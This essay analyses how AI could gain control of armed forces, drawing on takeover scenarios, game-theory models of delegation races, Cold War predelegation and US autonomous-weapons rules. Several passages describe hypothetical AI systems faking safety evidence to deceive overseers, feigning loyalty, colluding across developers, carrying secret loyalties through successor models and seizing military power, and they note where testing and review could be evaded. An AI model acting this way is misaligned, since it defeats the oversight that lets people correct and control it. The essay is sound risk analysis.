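The best argument that a military handover matters in itself is that it replaces soldiers, who can refuse to take part in a takeover. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade enough soldiers to join. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have even an attempt, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which gives them good reason to think a plot will fail.

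Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers would remove this obstacle. One person could then carry out a coup without human support. The plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Afterwards, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup.

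For this to work, the machines have to obey the plotter. Forethought doesn't think AI systems would be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure to make military ones follow the law. But it describes several ways that pressure could fail. During a crisis, a government might rush to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Or the head of an AI company could tell the company's AI to build a secret loyalty into its next model, which would pass it on to its successors until one of them was running weapons. The armed forces would test what they bought, but they might have less capable AI than the company did, and the models would be trying to pass the tests.

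Developers could try to build military AI that can refuse orders, as soldiers can. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and their operators are responsible for making sure that orders are legal. Forethought would like fully autonomous systems to judge legality themselves and sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists that it is lawful. It acknowledges that this might not happen, because commanders may not trust an AI to make such judgments, especially in legally complicated situations, and a leader could use another AI to write a convincing justification for the order.

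Forethought says little about misaligned AI, though it mentions that plotters might unknowingly use an AI that was only pretending to be loyal. Their coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI seized power itself. But much of Forethought's argument still applies when there is no human plotter. A misaligned AI would also find it far easier to use force if it didn't have to persuade soldiers. A secret loyalty is very like misalignment, except that the AI serves a hidden master instead of its own goals. Either could spread from one model to the next and survive testing. In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, much as the chief executive in Forethought's account designs AI to serve his own.

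The argument about badly designed chains of command doesn't apply to a takeover by AI, because it depends on the AI obeying someone. Forethought suggests dividing control of autonomous weapons among many officers so that no one person commands enough of them for a coup. That would restrain a president, but not an AI that was prepared to ignore all the officers. Teaching weapons to refuse unlawful orders could even help a misaligned AI, because its commanders might mistake its disobedience for a legal objection. Forethought also proposes buying military AI from several independent developers and fitting weapons with a simple off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. Both measures would help against human coups and AI takeover alike, but AI systems from different developers might still work together, as the American and Chinese ones do in AI 2027.

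The figure of a few battalions probably doesn't apply to an AI takeover either. A small force can win a coup because most other people, including most of the army, stand aside once the coup looks certain to succeed. They may be able to live with a new president, but they would have much more reason to keep fighting an AI that was openly hostile to all of them. The AI would therefore probably need a larger force, or a way to stop people from realising what was happening.

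Soldiers can only refuse an order if they realise something is wrong with it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army is still made up of people but relies on AI for strategic advice, and most of them use the same system. A group of senior officers hacks the system and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and is almost complete, and nobody seriously resists. A misaligned AI in the same advisory role could do this without any hackers. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore end their power to refuse, but a state could lose most of that protection earlier, when its officers began relying on a single AI to know what was happening.

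### Does the army come too late to matter?

Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman debated the importance of robot armies in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Shulman complained that the essay gave readers the impression that no robot army would seize control, citing a Vox article that described people becoming irrelevant rather than extinct. He thought the AI systems in these scenarios end up controlling or creating military force that humanity can't overcome, and that saying so helps people understand how the scenarios end.

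Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year of things going badly wrong, but thought the important failure would come earlier. An AI takeover should happen soon after it becomes possible, and there are easier ways to take over than winning a war against a united humanity. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, he wrote, "the ship is so sailed". He also worried that talk of killer robots makes alignment sound too easy. Developers can probably train AI systems not to do anything that looks terrible on video, but it is much harder to ensure that they still do what people want once the situation is too complicated for people to judge.

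Shulman and Christiano differ more in what they emphasise than in what they think happens. Shulman describes what makes the loss permanent, while Christiano describes what makes it likely. One way to test whether the handover decides the outcome is to ask whether the same story would end differently if the generals refused it.

The handover might not decide the outcome in AI 2027, which puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, before the military deployment. People probably still have the means to stop Agent-5 that month but are very unlikely to try. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee call a halt, and it makes sure that none appears. Senior officials are also becoming so reliant on its advice that losing access would soon feel like losing both their laptop and their best friend. If the generals refused to deploy it, those officials would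 probably overrule or replace them.

At the start of 2028, a defector with good evidence or a serious accident could still have changed the officials' minds, and they would have had an army to act with. Once Agent-5 was running the army, changing their minds would no longer have been enough. How much the handover matters in AI 2027 therefore depends on how likely such a surprise was. The scenario evidently treats it as unlikely, but it also gives Agent-5 an exceptionally good understanding of the people it is deceiving. A less skilful AI would face more surprises, so taking the army away from people would do more to protect it.

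The AI didn't need an army for most of the killing either, since it could presumably have made its biological weapons without military command. It did need its robot workforce, which came from zones that the two governments had created to speed up their military buildup. If the generals had refused the handover, Agent-5 would have needed another reason for governments to waive the rules and investors to put in trillions of dollars. A commercial boom might have been enough, as it is in Critch's story, but it would probably have been slower and given people more time to object.

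Political capture could go further. Another commenter on *What failure looks like* imagined AI taking over mostly through persuasion and getting rid of people only as an afterthought, once it was in control. Any fighting might be mostly between humans. An AI this persuasive would have little need to replace soldiers, because it could tell them what to do.

### When the handover decides the outcome

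The handover is decisive when people would otherwise have stopped the AI. That requires someone with authority to find out that the AI is misaligned, be willing to act, and still have enough reliable forces to do it. The AI must also be unable to win by some other means, such as a pathogen. For example, a defence ministry might put an AI in charge of most of its drones and discover convincing evidence of sabotage a month later. The ministry could shut down the AI's data centres if people still operated the drones, but an AI that controlled the drones might be able to use them to defend the data centres. A state that had also handed over its factories would be in much more danger, because the AI could hold out for longer.

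When leaders already accept whatever the AI recommends, the handover mostly confirms a loss of control that has already happened. AI 2027 is close to this, and so is *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where people have no independent way to learn that anything is wrong. In these cases, refusing to automate the army would preserve a last chance to regain control, but only if people could also see what the AI was doing again. The warning sign would be officials with no source of information except the AI, which could come well before any autonomous weapons.

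The handover is unnecessary if the AI can kill or disable most people without an army and then manage without human workers, which requires an extremely capable AI. It is also unnecessary if society depends so heavily on AI-run companies that no government dares to fight them. This could happen with less capable systems, but they would have to spread through nearly the whole economy.

The handover therefore matters most for an AI of intermediate ability, which is good enough for armies to want it but can't invent a way to take over without them. A slow takeover is more likely than a sudden one to include a period with such AI. Military decisions made during that period could have a large effect if it lasts for years, but if it lasts only a few months, as in AI 2027, the AI may stop needing an army soon after getting one.

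The answer may also differ from one country to another. Shulman imagines a world in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army remain under human control, and both the AI-controlled and human-controlled states survive. Japan has automated its army too, so the outcome in each country depends on whether its AI is aligned. A country that doubted its AI and kept human soldiers might avoid losing its own army, but it would still have to defend itself against the armies that other countries had lost to AI.

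## Would rivalry push states to take humans out of the loop?

A government that distrusts its own AI may still arm it if it fears a rival's AI more. Takeover accounts use this fear to explain why cautious generals would give up control, and the argument is usually about speed. If machines can find, choose and fire on a target before an officer finishes reading the screen, an army that waits for its officers will lose to one that lets its machines act alone.

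Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary and early advocate of military AI, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster. Scharre quoted the question in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez and compared the problem to high-frequency trading. Trading software reacts within milliseconds, too fast for people to step in, and markets have had "flash crashes" as a result. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing weapons escalate a fight before anyone can control it. No outside authority could pause such a war the way stock exchanges suspend trading when prices swing too far.

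The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has adopted the argument as policy. In January the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether that comparison is right depends on how large each risk is.

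Speed matters most in missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gives the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that American forces have 90 seconds to stop. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying that the missile may then split into decoys and several warheads. According to SecurityWeek, Michael argued that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that letting a machine fire would carry little risk in space, where the only target is an incoming weapon.

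Few military decisions have to be made in seconds. Moving a division takes days, and governments usually have time to deliberate before starting a war. The generals in AI 2027 give up control because the AI is a better strategist and weapons designer than anyone they have, not to gain a few seconds. But a general could lose a war by refusing better plans as well as faster ones, so the competitive argument doesn't depend on speed alone.

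### A worked game

A simple game shows how two states could both delegate while wishing that neither had. Each chooses whether to leave decisions to humans or hand them to AI. If neither delegates, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out. But each state that delegates adds an independent chance p of a disaster, such as an accidental war or an AI that turns on its owners, and a disaster makes both states lose 100. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

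Suppose p, the chance that one state's delegation causes a disaster, is 0.05, and each state loses 100 in a disaster. If only one state delegates, it gains 10 but has an expected loss of 5 from the risk, for a net of 5. Its rival loses 10 and bears the same risk, for a net of −15. If both delegate, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so each expects −9.75.

| | B keeps humans deciding | B delegates |
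|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans deciding** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: 5 |
| **A delegates** | A: 5, B: −15 | A: −9.75, B: −9.75 |

A does better by delegating whether B keeps humans deciding (5 against 0) or delegates (−9.75 against −15). B faces the same choice, so both delegate, although both would prefer that neither did (the top left corner). Trust alone doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by delegating. The two would need an agreement that they could enforce.

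A higher risk changes the result. Against a restrained rival, delegating is worth 10 − 100p, which falls to zero at p = 0.10. Against a rival that has already delegated, the limit is slightly higher, because a second disaster adds no further loss if the rival's machines have already caused one. Delegating then raises the chance of disaster by p(1 − p), and the expected loss exceeds the 10 points at stake once p passes about 0.113. Between the two limits, each state would do whatever it expected the other to do. Above 0.113, each holds back whatever the other does.

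The game's 10% limit on the chance of catastrophe is very high. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower than the game's limit. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

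The game supports that fear. If the loss from falling behind were more than 25 instead of 10, no value of p would make restraint the better reply to a rival that had delegated, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. A government that expects defeat to end the country could be in that position. It might still hold back, but only if it could be sure its rival would too.

Governments also don't know p, so they must act on an estimate. Suppose both estimate it at 0.05 when it is really 0.20. Each reasons correctly from that estimate and delegates, expecting a loss of 9.75, but the true chance of disaster is 36% and the true expected loss is 36.

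In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 shapes both estimates that matter. Its faked safety evidence makes relying on it seem less risky, and its warning about Chinese weapons makes falling behind seem more dangerous. Generals who analyzed this game perfectly would still reach the answer Agent-5 wanted. So the best protection may be evidence about the AI's reliability and about the enemy from a source the AI can't influence.

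### Does a greater danger slow the race?

In the worked game, a large enough risk makes both states stop. Published models of AI races disagree about whether this would happen.

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has the model closest to the worked game. Two countries are trying to build AI that can replace people at most economic and military work, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of finishing first, but if either country does it, both face the added danger. When the expected gain from accelerating outweighs that danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger outweighs the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, because a country can't avoid the danger by slowing down alone. So the countries may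 still race unless each can verify that the other is holding back.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is already this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think the assumptions that make winning attractive also make the race extremely dangerous, so two governments that care about survival should prefer to cooperate.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Tan considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes that the other will press on. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the risk of one gives neither side a reason to go second rather than first. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore wouldn't slow either side down, and neither would a smaller disaster that served as a warning.

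In the worked game, the danger still partly affects a state's choice, because holding back removes that state's own share of the risk. This seems closer to military delegation, where each country's machines could fail or rebel separately. An accident should therefore have some effect, since it would raise everyone's estimate of p. Tan's result fits better if one country's delegation is enough to doom both.

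Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which is doubtful for states with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI wouldn't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Nobody could test such an attack properly beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them another way. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could keep slower, human-run forces without risking conquest, though it might still lose a smaller war.

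Leaders may not see it that way, and Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that they act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares AI with other arms races, in which the side with fewer weapons could still threaten or deter its rival. Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and remained a serious threat at sea, and China deters the United States today with about 16% as many warheads. With AI, however, policymakers seem to regard falling behind as total defeat. Software is even harder to count than bombers, and false American fears of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" helped drive the arms race with the Soviet Union.

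### Cutting corners

States can reduce human control by degrees, for example by shortening a test or giving an officer ten seconds to approve a strike instead of a minute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team would hate to see another succeed. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

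In one case of the model, two teams know nobody's skill, including their own, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest. The chance of disaster is then 50% at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 80%. The races that worry military planners involve only a few countries but high enmity. For these races, the model suggests that better relations could reduce the danger even if the technology stayed the same.

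More surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if the two bitter rivals learn each other's skill, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has reason to take risks. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in the collection on international security that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, when states could misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable.

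Both could be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A government that learns its rival is two months behind has a reason to hurry, while one that learns its rival has kept a promise has a reason to keep its own. Promises to limit military delegation are hard to verify, because a state could take its drones' operators out of the loop with a software setting that no satellite would see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down, and finds that the longer rivals take to notice progress, the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Inspectors under one nuclear treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring neutrons, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, but no comparable method exists for checking what an AI will do.

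### What states delegated in the Cold War

Governments have already faced the threat of an attack that might leave no time to decide. In the 1950s, American leaders feared that a Soviet strike could destroy Washington before the president gave any order. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with predelegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to use a weapon without a further order. He approved a general authorisation in 1957, and senior commanders had written instructions by the end of 1959. The instructions allowed them to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft or to retaliate for a nuclear attack, but only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or whoever was acting in his place.

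Eisenhower worried that someone lower down might do something foolish, and so did later officials. In January 1961, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet military action. Kennedy left the instructions in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that local forces couldn't use them without a code from higher up.

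The Soviet Union had a similar fear in the early 1980s, when it believed that new American missiles might reach Moscow within minutes. It built a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", and put it into service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on the system, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system had lost contact with the military leadership, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers.

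Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, since retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. In that respect, delegating gave leaders more time to think, which is the opposite of what the speed argument predicts.

The clearest case of delegation to machines is on ships and in air defence batteries. Systems like Aegis and Patriot have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because a missile skimming the sea may come over the horizon little more than a minute before it hits. The crew still decides when to turn the mode on and off. These modes have caused fatal accidents, and Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces have seldom used them in combat.

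Caution has also led to deaths. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a gun that could have fired at the missiles automatically, but the crew hadn't switched it to that mode.

These cases only partly support the race argument. Fear of a sudden attack did lead states to delegate some of their most dangerous powers, but each arrangement covered a narrow task and depended on conditions that people had set beforehand. Washington and Moscow also adopted their nuclear arrangements in response to each other's missiles, rather than to each other's delegation as the game would suggest. Both kept the arrangements secret, so neither could have been copying the other.

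No navy has let a machine command a fleet in forty years of automatic ship defence, but this is only limited reassurance, because until recently no machine could have done it. Scharre expects people to be too slow for a growing share of combat over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to one another along a whole front. Human commanders might then be able to change the general plan but not intervene in the fighting, like coaches on the sidelines. They would have the same reason to switch to automatic control as a ship's crew facing missiles coming over the horizon, because people couldn't react in time.

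### Slow adoption

Scharre doesn't think this competition is an arms race, however. In the interview he estimated that AI accounted for only about 1% of the American defence budget. That figure may already be out of date, since the $55 billion in the title of The Cipher Brief's article is several times as much, although it includes autonomous weapons. Scharre argues that countries are competing to adopt AI, and that the winner will be whoever works out how to use it. Similarly, several armies had tanks before any of them knew how to use them, and cavalry officers were reluctant to learn.

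Horowitz's research on how military inventions spread also suggests that armed forces will move slowly. Inventions spread more slowly when they are expensive or require a force to reorganise. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required reorganisation, so most navies never built a serious carrier force, even after seeing what carriers did in the Second World War. AI software may be cheap to copy, but handing it command would require changes to training and promotions, and new rules about who is to blame when something goes wrong. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said that American and international law essentially require human responsibility for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system.

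In the worked game, a state that delegates alone gets its 10 points immediately. If delegation took ten years to pay off, its rival could watch for accidents and copy whatever worked, and might even gain by going second. This is a strong objection to stories in which armies transform themselves in a few months.

But slow adoption might not last through a war. Scharre calls battlefield results the ultimate arbiter, and says that armed forces are conservative partly because they can't know what will work until they fight. Losing badly to a more automated enemy would push an army to change much more than any strategy document could. This is why Scharre, who doubts that there is an arms race in spending, still fears a race in speed. Officers who would prefer to keep control might give it up because the other side already had.

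Very capable AI could also remove some of the obstacles by writing software to connect old equipment, retraining staff and running thousands of simulated battles to find good tactics. In AI 2027, Agent-5 does roughly this, managing the buildup as well as designing the weapons. Budgets and laws would still be obstacles, and nobody could be sure that tactics from a simulation would work against a real enemy.

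### Would any government delegate a nuclear launch?

AI Frontiers argues that no government will ever let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might trick it with false inputs. The article's main argument is that politicians have great confidence in their own judgment and wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the power to order a launch. Current nuclear commitments also favor keeping the launch decision with humans.

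The Cold War record is mostly consistent with this, although Eisenhower did delegate part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to senior officers, because he feared he might be dead when it had to be made. Soviet planners considered leaving the decision to a machine but chose to keep a crew. Leaders may therefore consider delegating a launch, but they have preferred to delegate it to people.

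Even if AI Frontiers is right about nuclear weapons, its argument doesn't extend to the rest of the armed forces, and a president could keep sole control of the nuclear arsenal but still lose control of the army. Nuclear targets are mostly large, fixed and chosen in advance, so finding them faster has little value. Conventional targets move, and the article explains that armed forces want AI to find them, strike them and check the result before they move again. In AI 2027, generals hand this kind of force over to AI, along with the arms industry.

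Automating conventional weapons could also put pressure on nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers notes that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a missile attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI for navigation, could cut this to under ten. People would still decide, but with less time to recognise a false alarm. A government in that situation might again find a system like Perimeter attractive.

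### Stopping the rival instead

A state that fears a rival's AI could sabotage it instead of trying to match it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear balance. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, since they would be in danger whether the country kept control of its AI or lost it. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and nearly impossible to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long.

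In the worked game, a threat to wreck a rival's AI before it became useful would take away the 10 points a state gets for being the only one to delegate. A government that expected its rivals to carry out this threat would have little reason to race, and it would have time to find out whether its AI was safe.

But the proposal is aimed at AI projects, and a military handover would mostly come after they succeed. Once a rival has trained a system and copied it onto thousands of drones and command posts, there is no single building to attack. The handover might also happen in small steps, none alarming enough to justify bombing another country. Hendrycks and his co-authors also don't want states to give up military AI. They describe AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in command, as increasingly essential to military strength.

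Sabotage might even encourage states to delegate to AI. A state that expected cyberattacks on its data centres at any moment would want defences that could respond without waiting for approval, and AI would be the obvious choice to run them.

### Commanders who want to keep command

Officers have their own reasons to resist. Generals have spent their careers earning command, and few would want to supervise a machine that does it better. Senior American officers usually tell Scharre that they want humans in control, even though official policy doesn't require a human in the loop. He attributes this to healthy scepticism about systems that sometimes make mistakes. In the worked game, a general who values command for its own sake would give a few more points to keeping decisions with humans, which could change the result when the risk is close to the limit.

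Their superiors may not share that interest. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and counted barriers in testing as an operational risk. According to AI Frontiers, China's leaders want AI that helps them direct operations from Beijing. A ruler who worries about disloyal generals could see obedient machines as a way to keep power. But if the AI were misaligned, he would have removed the soldiers who could refuse its orders.

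The desire to keep command also protects only against changes that look like losing it. A general will probably object to an order that makes an AI the commander-in-chief, but may welcome an assistant that drafts plans and summarises intelligence, because the work gets better and the general still signs the orders. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect control to pass to AI through small, seemingly sensible decisions like this that save time or money. In AI 2027, officials continue to approve Agent-5's recommendations but almost never reject one.

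## What do American rules and doctrine allow?

The United States has no law against autonomous weapons. It has a Pentagon directive on how officials approve them, a targeting doctrine that the public can't read, and proposals in Congress. In AI 2027, generals use Agent-5 to design weapons, run drones and command forces. American rules would delay the drones, but they apply much less to an AI that plans or commands, and hardly at all to one that runs factories.

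### Three officials can approve an autonomous weapon

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban any class of weapon, and because it is an internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

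Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. The definition includes systems that a person watches and can override, so it covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. The Harpy is therefore autonomous, because it dives at any radar that fits its criteria, while a missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

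The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. If Agent-5 in AI 2027 chose the targets for a fleet of drones, it wouldn't count as their operator, so the Pentagon couldn't use its choices to classify the drones as semi-autonomous.

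Developers must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. An officer who sends drones to hunt enemy ships in one stretch of sea for one afternoon has exercised some judgement, but so has an officer who tells an AI to win the war, though much less. The directive comes closest to distinguishing these cases when it requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for more input. Agent-5 could meet that requirement if the commander's intentions were broad enough.

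The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon sometimes describes it differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, but Agent-5's drones could also meet that standard.

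Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must then confirm that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that trained operators can understand it and turn it off. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version with substantially different algorithms, missions or targets may need both approvals again.

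Officials who applied these rules strictly would struggle to put generations of new weapons into service within a few months, as happens in AI 2027. For example, they would have to decide whether each update to Agent-5 was a substantial change to every drone that used it. But Agent-5 would have designed those drones and would probably help the officials judge them, and the officials might well be among the senior people who already rely on its advice.

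The directive's definition of failure wouldn't make reviewers more suspicious, because it lists causes such as coding errors, jamming, enemy hackers and unexpected situations on the battlefield, but not a system that works perfectly and pursues a different goal. The list is open-ended, though, and testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", so a reviewer could raise the subject. Outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, a spokesperson said the Pentagon couldn't comment on the review of any particular system.

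### Ways around the review

Some autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed ship from fast or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not people. Aegis and Patriot fit this description. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

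Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous by how the Pentagon intends to use it, not by what it can do. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of policy. A commander who wanted to use one autonomously would first need the senior approval that the exemption had waived, and this safeguard depends on commanders following the rule.

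In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if one of the senior reviewing officials asks. The need in AI 2027 would be about as urgent as any, because the generals believe that China is preparing a nuclear first strike. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification would let members of Congress object to a waiver but not block it.

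The directive also doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. Its rules apply unevenly to what Agent-5 offers the generals.

| What Agent-5 supplies in AI 2027 | Would the 2023 directive require senior review? |
|---|---|
| Undersea drones that tail enemy submarines, ready to attack | Yes, if they can attack without an operator choosing the target |
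| Small explosive drones that need no radio signal | Yes, if they choose their own targets |
| Supervised interceptors that protect a base or crewed ship | No, because local defence is exempt |
| Cyberattacks | No, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Robots that build weapons | No, because they are unarmed |
| Intelligence analysis and war plans | Probably not, because software that only advises is not normally a weapon system |
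| Command of armed drones | Probably, if Agent-5 chooses the targets; probably not, if an officer approves each one |

Command is the most awkward case. If Agent-5 picked targets and sent drones to attack them, the AI and the drones together would seem to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. If an officer approved each target, the drones would instead be semi-autonomous, and Agent-5 would be a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends actions to a commander who formally decides. No senior official would then have to review the arrangement. Since people in AI 2027 almost never reject Agent-5's recommendations, the officer's approval would leave Agent-5 largely in command.

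Because of this gap, CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software as a weapon in its own right. CNN reports that the law also sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, beyond making commanders responsible for their decisions and the consequences.

### A targeting doctrine that few people have read

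The guidance closest to planning is targeting doctrine, which covers how a force chooses, approves and strikes targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but didn't publish it, and Bloomberg revealed its existence on 25 June, based on internal documents. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays Bloomberg's report, existing procedures assume that a human starts each action. The new text anticipates systems in which AI could start some steps while a human supervises. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's phrase, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

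The size of this change depends on which actions the AI takes. It might send a surveillance drone to look at a suspicious building, or add the building to a list of possible targets, and an officer would still decide whether to bomb it. Or it might begin the strike itself and leave the officer a few seconds to call it off. Wondrasek leans towards the second reading, but the phrase fits both. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every engagement. That supports the first reading, but the official was describing current tools, and the doctrine is written with later ones in mind.

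Even on the milder reading, an AI that decided where to point the sensors would help decide which targets commanders heard about.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but Wondrasek reports that it gives no ethical guidelines. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from military operations. If so, Hegseth's hurry doesn't fully explain the change, and a more cautious successor might keep it.

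Retired general Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, that the American military isn't using AI to replace humans but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to. American restraint may depend on what those countries do. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 makes the same argument to the generals.

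### An order to move faster

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. They must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. They also had 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they could bring in new models quickly from several suppliers.

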